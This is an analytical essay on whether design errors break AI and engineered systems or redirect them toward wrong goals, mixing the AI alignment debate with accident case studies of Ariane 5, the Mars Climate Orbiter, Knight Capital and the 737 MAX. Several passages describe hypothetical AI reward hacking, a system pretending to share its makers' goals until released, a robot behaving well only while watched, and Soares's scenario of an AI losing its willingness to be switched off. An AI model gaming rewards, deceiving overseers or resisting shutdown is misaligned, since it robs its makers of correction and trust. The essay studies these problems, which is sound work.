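# Do design errors usually destroy capability or redirect it toward wrong goals?

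## What the question asks and how the two outcomes are told apart

A design error may stop a system from working, or the system may keep working well but produce something nobody wanted. At the end of March 2012, a leap-year bug left some TomTom satellite navigators unable to find their own position. Drivers saw a grey screen and an error message about a missing GPS signal, according to UPI's *Hardware 'bug' hits TomTom nav devices* (2012). The company's statement in GPS World's *Leap Year Confuses TomTom PNDs* traced the fault to a supplier's software in the GPS receiver. Google Maps, by contrast, gave usable directions to the wrong place. It led people on their way to Preikestolen, a famous Norwegian cliff, to Fossmork, 20 miles away, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google Maps Glitch Sends Tourists to the Wrong Norwegian Town*.

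Clocks show the same contrast. A stopped clock is useless. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), describes a clock whose owner takes it from California to Australia, where it still accurately keeps California time.

A *design error* is any mistake by the makers of a system in its code, objective, training data or training conditions. A *specification error* is a design error in the statement of what the system should achieve, such as a wrong target value. In an example from the Smithsonian article, hundreds of visitors turned up at a Canadian ranch because a map listed the rancher's address as the location of a popular hiking trail. The *intended goal* is what the makers wanted the system to achieve. *Capability failure* means that the system crashes, gets stuck or otherwise stops doing anything effective. *Redirection* means that the system keeps its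 competence but uses it for an outcome its makers did not intend.

Users can also redirect a system toward the wrong goal. AP (2009) reported that a Swedish couple trying to reach the island of Capri misspelt its name on their car's GPS and drove to Carpi, some 400 miles away. This was not a design error, but the GPS worked the same way it would have if its maker had entered the wrong destination.

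The definitions classify errors by their outcome, whereas much of the AI safety literature classifies them by their source. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) separates three sources of accidents: a wrong objective, a correct objective that is impractical to check often, and a correct objective undone by poor training data or too weak a model. A mistake in either the data or the objective can destroy a system's capability or redirect it toward a wrong goal, so the source of an error doesn't determine its outcome.

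### A robot paid for dirt

Russell and Norvig suggest that a plausible way to score a vacuum-cleaning agent is by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for", since some clever agent will carry in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and earn a good score. The owner wants a clean floor, but cleanness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt.

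Today's makers would probably train such a robot by reinforcement learning. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action based on its sensor readings. A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, assigns a *reward*, the score that training is meant to increase. The reward is a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which takes the state of the world before an action, the action and the state afterwards, and returns a number. For this robot, the number could be the grams of dirt that entered the bin.

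At first the policy acts more or less at random. Occasionally the brush passes over some dirt and the reward goes up. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that came before a high reward more likely, and the robot tries again, many thousands of times. The makers supply a score and a place to practise, but they don't write the goal "keep the floor clean" into the network, so any policy that scores well during practice will pass.

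Dirt in the bin is a *proxy*, meaning something that tracks the intended goal in training or testing but may not elsewhere. Suppose that 200 grams of dirt fall on the floor each day and that the robot trains in a bare room with a sealed bin. It can earn at most 200, which it does by leaving the floor clean. In a house where the bin opens, the same reward function gives 400 to a robot that empties the bin onto the carpet and vacuums again, or 600 if it has time to do this twice.

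Here the makers put the proxy into the reward themselves, but a policy can also learn a proxy when the reward is correct. Suppose an inspector scores the floor accurately, but every mess in the training room is under a table. "Clean the floor" and "vacuum under tables" then earn the same score. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem using two settings of the network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, including the network's random starting weights. When the trained network competently pursues the wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralization.

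Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the proxies an agent picks up to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they either rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

A proxy usually diverges from the goal *out of distribution*, in situations that differ systematically from those seen in training. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learned its strategies in an office and then goes to work on a factory floor, where those strategies might be dangerous. An office with the desks moved around would be only an ordinary variation. On the factory floor, the robot could lose its capability and tangle itself in the first cable it meets, or it could stay capable and move expertly between the machines, vacuuming up small parts that the workers need.

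### Between the two ends

Many design errors neither destroy a system's capability nor redirect it toward a wrong goal. The mildest just make the system somewhat worse. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied "silent errors" in the software that runs language models for users, which are bugs that lower output quality without triggering any alert. One such bug, in a widely used program called vLLM, cut the Gemma 3 model's accuracy on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it. Asked for the total of a food order, the model answered $29 on correct software. On the buggy software, it priced the food at $45 instead of $20, added a $9 delivery fee and gave a total of $100, which doesn't follow even from its own figures. The model was still working, since it wrote fluent sentences in a tidy layout, but nothing suggests that its mistakes served any goal,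 so the bug had not redirected it either.

Partial competence also falls between the two outcomes. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If the ball is removed on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Each movement is skilled, but together they achieve nothing. By the definitions above, this is a capability failure, even though most of the capability remains.

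A wrong goal can also look like incompetence from outside. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, cites an image classifier that learned to treat tumours photographed next to a ruler as malignant. One could describe it as good at the wrong task or as unable to recognise cancer in more varied pictures, and both descriptions would be true. Hadshar adds that false statements by language models are similarly ambiguous, and reports an interviewee's view that it is a judgement call whether to attribute them to a badly specified goal or a capability failure.

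*2-D Robustness*, a short online note on how learned systems fail in new situations, suggests measuring on two separate axes how well a system's capabilities hold up and how well its objective does. The makers of some systems might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, and a single scale can't reflect that preference because more robustness always counts as better on it. The note says there is no obvious way to measure either axis. In practice, one has to ask about particular skills and outcomes.

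### Three questions to put to a case

The two outcomes differ in which skills still work after the error. A low score fits both, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. Shah and colleagues offer a provisional test, which counts a model as capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. For example, the robot that keeps emptying its bin on the carpet could be retrained briefly with an inspector's accurate score. If it soon keeps the floor clean, its steering and suction control survived the error, but if it needs as much training as a new robot, they did not.

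**Does the behaviour consistently bring about one particular outcome?** Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, without further tuning. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. By this definition alone, a robot stuck in a corner would qualify, because it performs the task of staying there perfectly. To exclude such cases, they require in their own examples that the task be non-trivial and that the system come close to the best possible score on it.

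Langosco and colleagues make the comparison explicit. Let τ be a record of what the system did in the new environment. They compute how probable τ would be for an agent that pursues some reward, averaged over the candidate rewards:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

Here η_agt(R) is the weight given in advance to each candidate reward R. The same calculation for "devices", fixed rules that optimise nothing, gives p_dev(τ). Behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. The rule "the wheels turn and it does not move" predicts the jammed robot's record at least as well as any goal does. A robot that finds the garden door in ten different houses and brings back soil each time is much harder to explain as a device.

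The answer still depends on which rewards and devices one includes, and commenters under *2-D Robustness* debated whether behaviour can be split up in this way at all. A robot whose planner searches badly will do poorly even with the right reward, but an observer who assumed that it planned well would infer a strange goal from its movements. One commenter granted that no fully principled division exists for such agents, but replied that people can learn more than the movements show by retraining the system a little, or instructing it differently, and seeing what changes. That seems right to me only if they check the system's skills first, without assuming that it plans well.

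Successful behaviour can also be misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that it becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well for as long as doing so serves that objective. Telling the two outcomes apart therefore requires observing the system in varied situations, including some where the proxy and the intended goal favour different actions. For language models, researchers have begun to measure consistency using error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts.

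We can tell the two outcomes apart by asking whether more skill would make the result worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) shows why, using the example of a policy that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), gives the probability of each next state of the world, given the last state and action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates the reward that a state brings. The planner generates possible sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each one leads, scores the predicted states with the reward model and picks the sequence with the highest total.

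Suppose a cleaning robot keeps hitting the sofa because its transition model misjudges where the sofa is. A better transition model fixes this. Now suppose the transition model is poor and the reward model is also biased, so that it rewards a full bin instead of a clean floor. The robot cannot predict what lies behind the garden door, so it vacuums the living room, and its owner is content. With a better transition model, it would predict that a trip to the flower bed fills the bin faster than anything indoors, and it would go there instead. Ngo and colleagues conclude more generally that steps which normally improve performance in new situations may do nothing, or do harm, when the goal is wrong.

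The answer can change as the system becomes more capable. Even with the faulty reward, a robot that gets slightly better at finding dirt leaves a cleaner floor. The problem starts only once it can reach the flower bed. Most trained systems have no separate transition model to upgrade, so experimenters have to compare weaker and stronger versions of the whole system.

### "Usually", among which errors?

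A claim about what errors usually do needs a defined set of errors to count. The widest set is all errors made, and studies of software faults come closest to covering it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures reported by people who run or adapt the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen on their own machines. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) sorted bugs in two language-model libraries, Transformers and vLLM.

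| Errors counted | Crash | Wrong output | Hang | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, all 705 failures | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, the 101 software defects | 34.7% | 62.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| *The Foundation Cracks*, Transformers | 56.5% | 36.5% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| *The Foundation Cracks*, vLLM | 47.0% | 43.4% | 1.2% | 7.2% |

Crashes are the most common failure in three of the four rows. In the second row, wrong output is more common. That row excludes failures that Yu and colleagues attribute to causes such as incompatible libraries, scarce memory and users' wrong settings, and it is arguably the fairer one because a design error is a mistake by the makers. But wrong output is very different from redirection. Of the 239 cases of wrong output in the full set, the largest group, 94, were meaningless or garbled text, and another 46 were repetition. Neither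 study has a category for a system that competently pursues a different goal, so their figures don't show how often that happens.

Testing removes most plain capability failures, because a robot that will not start never leaves the factory. It also removes conspicuous redirection, because a robot that drags soil across the carpet in front of its makers will not go on sale. Hadshar similarly argues that systems with badly wrong learned goals are unlikely to reach users if the wrong goal also spoils their performance. The errors that survive testing are those whose effects look like success under test conditions and those too slight for anyone to notice. The silent errors studied by Gu and colleagues are mostly slight. Of the resolved cases, 43.8% showed up as lower accuracy in text that still looked valid.

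The third class is errors in highly capable systems. A system with few skills has little to redirect. Russell and Norvig's warning concerns "some clever agent", and a vacuum cleaner that can only roll forward and turn at walls would do no harm under the same faulty score. But if "highly capable" means capable after the error, the definition excludes errors that destroyed capability, and redirection will seem more common whatever the evidence. The class therefore has to cover errors in systems that were capable beforehand, or that the same training would have made capable without the error.

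## The arguments for expecting a broken system and for expecting a competent one

People began arguing about design errors in highly capable AI long before any existed, so they argued over imagined cases. The best known came from a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. He suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked in a draft book chapter whether such a recogniser would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as happy. If it did, a superintelligent machine might cover the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

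In this story, the recogniser acts as a grader, the smile is a proxy for happiness, and the machine remains fully competent. Critics replied that such a gross error would have ruined the machine long before it could act as the story describes.

### The case for breakage

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the story contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a mailing-list post, Hibbard (2006) made the same objection about the makers, who supposedly succeed at intelligence in general but fail absurdly at the one part that recognises people. This version is harder to answer because recognising faces and predicting how matter behaves both depend on learning from examples, so a team that is very bad at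 the first will probably not produce a superintelligence.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises a family of such stories. In the title example, an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore points out that an AI this powerful would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short for lack of time. Yet the story only works if the AI doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error. Loosemore calls the hidden assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which no evidence of faulty reasoning can make the AI reconsider a conclusion it has reached.

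An AI that knows it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible has a contradiction at the centre of its design. That contradiction would be unlikely to affect only this one plan. An AI that dismisses evidence of its own mistakes would have done so throughout its development, whenever an experiment failed or a map turned out to be wrong, and would never have become powerful enough to threaten anyone. On this view, the error destroys capability. Loosemore also allows for a third outcome, in which the AI notices the contradiction and redesigns itself to remove it.

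The argument depends partly on how the AI is built. Loosemore contrasts systems that reason with explicit statements, including one that states the goal, with systems made of many small elements that reach a decision by satisfying many weak constraints at once. In the second kind, one wrong entry can't control the decision, because the rest of the system's knowledge counteracts it. Loosemore counts people as about seven billion working examples of the second kind, and finds no working examples of the first at human level. Today's neural networks look more like the second kind inside. But reinforcement learning still adjusts all those elements to raise a single number, so an error in that number can affect every one of them.

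In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion by considering how engineers work. He argued that a system's intelligence and its goals usually improve together, whereas the classic stories treat them as separate parts, as though the makers could finish the intelligence and then get the goals wrong. A thermostat gets better by holding the temperature closer to what people want, and a house-cleaning robot gets better as it learns more about its owner's preferences.

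For example, if the robot rewarded for collecting dirt tips soil onto the carpet in an early trial, its makers will conclude that they have built a bad vacuum cleaner, however well it steers. They will fix the reward before they spend more money on the steering. Garfinkel's argument requires the wrong goal to show during development, but it doesn't require the machine to notice its error or care about it, so most of the replies to Hibbard and Loosemore don't refute it.

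### Knowing what the makers meant

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from Hibbard's own goal. A machine that makes smileys looks stupid to someone who wants happy people, but it is doing very well at the goal it has. Yudkowsky compared this to an often-told story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to spot tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could have learned the same thing. He also wrote that nobody hands an AI its code to check for mistakes and give back: "The AI *is* the code."

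Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, in a passage Loosemore quotes, defines a technical failure as one in which the code runs faithfully as written but does not do what its makers think it does. A piece on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's essays, explains why intelligence doesn't fix this by itself. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, found better moves than its programmers could have, but every move still resulted from a chain of causes that began with their code. If nothing in that chain makes a machine pursue what its makers meant, it won't do so just because their meaning is obvious.

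Ngo and colleagues describe a planner that keeps its model of the world separate from its model of the reward. Hibbard's contradiction disappears if the machine is built this way. Its world model may distinguish smileys from faces perfectly, while its reward model, a recogniser that engineers trained earlier and then froze, still assigns the maximum reward to a smiley.

Hibbard answered this too, arguing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) disputes that accuracy on examples is enough. Even after a million training cases, the simplest boundary around the "happy" ones may still include other objects that a superintelligence could design. And a flawless recogniser of smiling human faces would still give the machine a reason to produce as many of them as the available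 matter allows, whether or not anyone was happy.

By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning and uses the agreement of the people it currently recognises as feedback. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. The change seems to help while people can still object, since someone can tell the machine that a smiley is not a person. It stops helping if the recogniser ever counts a doll as a person, because the doll's agreement would then count as feedback too.

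The same separation of knowledge from reward weakens Loosemore's argument. According to a reply to Loosemore, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an AI can be perfectly humble about its beliefs and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken. Suppose its goal is to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a state extracted from training data. It will change its plan if the programmers show it that the drip won't produce that state, but if they show it that they never wanted that state, it may agree and still pursue it.

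The answer depends heavily on how the machine is given its goal. If the goal is a sentence such as "make people happy", the machine has to interpret it. A machine that thinks the sentence means a compulsory dopamine drip has made a factual mistake about language, and Loosemore is right that it would probably misread a great deal else. If the goal is a trained scoring function, the machine has nothing to interpret and no mistake to find. Language models fall between the two. They take their instructions in words and use the same knowledge to understand them as to carry them out. But they follow instructions because they were trained to, and the reward in that training may be wrong.

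Loosemore also suggested adding checking code, which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. It would not if it had a strict rule about the order, but the makers have to specify that rule too. A machine could get permission to build some useful-sounding equipment that would then give it the means to secure every later approval. Checking code therefore reduces the damage from one specification error but creates a chance to make another, and which is worse depends on how carefully people write the checking code.

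### "Reality hits back"

These replies show that a competent machine with a wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely. Yudkowsky's allies argue that it is likely, under the slogan "reality hits back". A false belief leads to failed predictions, which push a learning system to correct it. Good reasoning is also useful in every field, so a defect that spoils a system's astrophysics will probably spoil its economics too. But a wrong goal doesn't cause failed predictions. A machine that cares only about calculating digits of pi can be as good at physics as one that cares about people. If it believes that pleasing its makers is the best way to get more computers for its calculations, it may even behave the same way in training.

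Nate Soares, also of MIRI, uses this asymmetry to predict that as AI systems become more capable, their capabilities will generalise further than their alignment, meaning the match between their goals and their makers'. He describes general competence as an "attractor well" because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, and a system that has learned some of them is well placed to learn the rest. But competence leaves open what the system uses it for, and he argues that no comparable force pulls the system's goals toward what its makers want. He supports this with an analogy to human evolution.

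In one of Soares's illustrations, a fictional company trains its systems in many games and simulated worlds. The systems pursue objectives described in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and give good answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system starts to work well in situations far outside its training, a change that Soares calls the "sharp left turn". It keeps its skills but loses its willingness to be switched off, because staying on is useful for almost any goal, and a system that is now good at finding useful strategies will find that one.

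The forecast is hard to test in advance. Soares says that an AI's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, and admits that people who doubt the model now may keep doubting it until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without the sharp turn might too. But Soares does not specify those thresholds and expects only to recognise them on sight, so other people cannot easily tell when the forecast has failed.

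The most direct objection to "reality hits back" is that training can also correct goals, because developers choose what it rewards. If half of the examples reward a language model for treating people well, treating them badly is penalized as much as getting a fact wrong. The feedback can also become more precise over time. A model that learns never to lie, and is then penalized for telling a murderer where the victim is hiding, will learn the exception. Training may therefore exert some pull from half-right values toward fully right ones, as long as someone keeps penalizing the mistakes.

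Defenders of the slogan answer that such marks measure what the grader sees, so training will reinforce a false answer if it convinces the grader. That is true, but it is a narrower claim than the original one. Let π₁ be a policy that pursues the intended goal, π₂ a policy that pursues the proxy, and J(π) the average reward that policy π earns in training. If the two policies differ in training in ways the grader can detect, then J(π₁) > J(π₂) under a sound grader, and the reward favors π₁. If they differ only in ways the grader cannot detect or in situations that never arise in training, then J(π₁) = J(π₂), and the reward favors neither.

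The same holds for beliefs. A cleaning robot that has only been indoors could believe that gardens are carpeted, and nothing in its training would correct it. When the robot goes outside and its wheels sink into a flower bed, it will revise the belief without help if it can still learn, because the mistake interferes with its goal. Pursuing a wrong goal gives the robot no similar reason to revise that goal, so someone else has to notice the error and be able to intervene. The asymmetry between wrong beliefs and wrong goals is therefore real, but it is smallest during closely supervised training and greatest when a system learns or reasons for itself without supervision.

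### How wrong a learned goal would be

Even a wrong goal that the grader fails to catch may be nearly right. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses *d* for the distance between human values and the values an AI learns from examples, and asks how large it would be. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, since a future designed without regard for boredom, for example, might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that leaving out a whole component is a mistake people make when they write a list from memory. Image generators that learned from photographs don't produce faces without noses. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, *d* may be small, and more training data should make it smaller.

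*d* does not have to be zero either. People's values differ, and nobody regards a future shaped by somebody else's values as equivalent to extinction. Grace names two things that could make *d* too large. The first is that a finite set of examples never completely determines the learned function. The second is that a system that understands its situation could pretend to share its makers' goals until they release it, in which case its real goal could be almost anything.

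The comparison with faces is imperfect because a generator of ordinary faces draws typical samples, whereas a machine that maximises a score searches for the most extreme case it can reach. Yudkowsky worried about objects that a superintelligence designs to satisfy a recogniser, and a recogniser could misjudge these objects even if it classified every ordinary photograph correctly. How much this matters depends on how hard the system searches, and agents that exploit a flawed reward tend to get better at exploiting it as they become more capable.

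Grace doubts that most systems would search so hard. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then Y", without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Grace calls such systems weak pseudo-agents and expects there to be a market for them, because customers do not want destructive side effects. If one of them has a slightly wrong goal, it will do slightly wrong things in familiar surroundings, but in unfamiliar ones its rules will stop fitting and it is more likely to fail than to pursue the wrong goal competently. The case for expecting a broken system is therefore stronger for systems that plan less.

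### Selection by testing

Yudkowsky's side has another argument, which holds even if most design errors do break systems. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an early version, in which Yudkowsky predicted that an AI rewarded for human happiness would appear to work as long as it either was unable to replace people with tiny mannequins or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky describes the same AI making existing people smile, so that its early tests seem to confirm the method, whereas a broken machine would have failed them.

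An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a system's makers commit 100 errors, of which 90 break the system and 10 redirect it. Their tests catch 99% of the breaking errors but only 50% of the redirecting ones, so on average 0.9 breaking errors and 5 redirecting errors remain. Testing has raised the share of redirecting errors from 10% to about 85%.

In general, if *b* errors break the system and *r* redirect it, and tests catch fractions *c*_b and *c*_r of them, the ratio of surviving redirections to surviving breakages is

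(r / b) × (1 − c_r) / (1 − c_b)

which here is (10/90) × (0.5/0.01), or about 5.6. The second factor does the work. A redirection is 50 times as likely to slip through as a breakage, which more than makes up for breakages being nine times as common. Modest changes to the numbers reverse the result:

| What changes | Breakages left | Redirections left | Redirections as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 5 | 85% |
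| Tests catch only 90% of breakages | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Tests catch 95% of redirections | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 99 errors break the system and 1 redirects it | 0.99 | 0.5 | 34% |

The third row is close to what Garfinkel would expect for a household robot, whose wrong goal shows up as bad work during development. Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser is at the opposite extreme, because no test on a weak version reveals what a strong version will do. They disagree largely about *c*_r, and it is quite possible that both are right about different systems.

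The example also leaves out errors that only make a system slightly worse. If the makers commit 20 of these and the tests catch a quarter of them, 15 survive, and the share of redirections among all surviving errors falls from 85% to 24%. Testing also halved the number of redirections in the example, from 10 to 5, even though it raised their share of the serious errors. The makers are therefore better off for having tested, although most of the serious errors that remain are the kind they find hardest to see.

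The catch rate for redirections also depends on what the makers do when a test fails. Finding the cause and correcting the reward removes the error, but retraining the robot until it passes may produce one that leaves the soil alone only while the inspector is in the room. The error would then count as caught even though it was still there.

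## Engineering accidents: a rocket, a Mars probe, a trading system and an airliner

Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Loosemore argued about machines that nobody had built, but accident investigators can often trace an error in a real system from the code to the resulting failure. Official reports do this for an Ariane 5 rocket (1996), NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter (1999), Knight Capital's share-trading system (2012) and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner (2018 and 2019). These accidents show how the sound parts of a system behave when another part gives them a false number. They can't show what training does to a goal, because none of these systems learned from data.

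*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the main terms for such failures in dependable computing. In a halt, the system stops delivering anything new. In a content failure it delivers wrong information, and in a timing failure it delivers information too early or too late. A failure is signalled if it comes with a warning and unsignalled if it does not. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell) adds that a service can fail either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for.

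A halt is a capability failure. Content failures are harder to classify because they include both gibberish and precise answers to the wrong question.

### Ariane 5: a shutdown, then a violent correction

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby. The units used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's angle and speed, and a main computer turned their measurements into commands for the engine nozzles.

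The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a software function that aligned the rocket's inertial reference units before lift-off and did nothing useful in flight. On the older Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its makers kept the software because it had worked well on Ariane 4.

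One of the function's internal values depended on horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 builds up five times as fast as Ariane 4. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the value went over the limit.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected only four to limit the load on the unit's computer, reasoning that the other three would stay within safe bounds. The specification also required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. That is sensible for a random hardware fault, because the other unit can take over, but both units had the same software. The standby shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.

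The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, and the main computer processed it as flight data. The computer calculated a large deviation that had not occurred and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow. At 39 seconds it began to break up, and its self-destruct system then worked as designed.

Almost everything on the rocket was in good order, including the two inertial units, which the board calls "still healthy" when they switched off. The board says the overflow didn't cause the loss by itself, since the units could have kept sending their best estimates, so the same coding mistake might have had no effect on the flight. It became a capability failure because the shutdown rule switched the inertial units off. The main computer then accepted the diagnostic data and, as a result, steered the rocket hard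 in the wrong direction for two seconds.

### Mars Climate Orbiter: sound navigation from a wrong number

The Mars Climate Orbiter worked normally until contact ended. It used flywheels to control which way it pointed, and sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel gradually spun them up. To slow them, the spacecraft fired small thrusters, which also changed its course slightly. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the results to estimate the spacecraft's path.

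NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that this software gave the impulse, force multiplied by time, in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds its specification required. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. Each error was small, but the firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because engineers had dropped a plan to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect of sunlight and had not told the navigators.

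The figures for the closest approach to Mars show how the error came to light too late:

| When | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September 1999 | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates over the following week | 150–170 km |
| Lowest estimate, about an hour before arrival | 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive | 80 km |
| Estimate after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

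On 23 September the orbiter started its main engine, passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted and did not reappear. It either burned up in the atmosphere or flew back out into an orbit around the Sun.

There had been evidence of the error for months. Within a week of starting to use the thruster files in April, the navigators saw that something was wrong with them. But they could measure the spacecraft's motion directly only along the line of sight from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across it. Estimates based on those measurements alone consistently put the path closer to Mars than other estimates did, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The spacecraft also did the same calculation on board, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*,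 the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, emphasised this failure to recognise and correct a "simple error".

### Knight Capital: orders with nothing to stop them

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent out one or more smaller orders to fill it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

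Knight stopped using a function named Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed code for a new trading programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

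On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which now had no counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost over $460 million. The loss brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

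The router could still trade effectively. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the shares traded while the price moved by over 10%. Another part of Knight's system correctly recorded that the customers' orders were full, but that information never reached the router. The staff suspected the new code and made things worse by removing it from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

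### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a tail that kept moving

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. Boeing gave the 737 MAX flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the plane's handling at high angles. When the angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

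Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Indonesian investigation agency KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Whenever the pilots used their trim switches to raise the nose, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

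The investigators' timeline lists 26 of these commands in about six and a half minutes. The captain kept the plane roughly level through the first 21 and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo the later commands. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with over 90 pounds of force, but the plane was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and everyone on board died in the crash.

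The design error was to let a single sensor move the tail again and again, not the sensor fault itself. KNKT concludes that MCAS was not fail-safe and had no redundancy. Other decisions by the makers made this worse. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops the tail from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because it would have prevented MCAS from working. A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on planes with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds.

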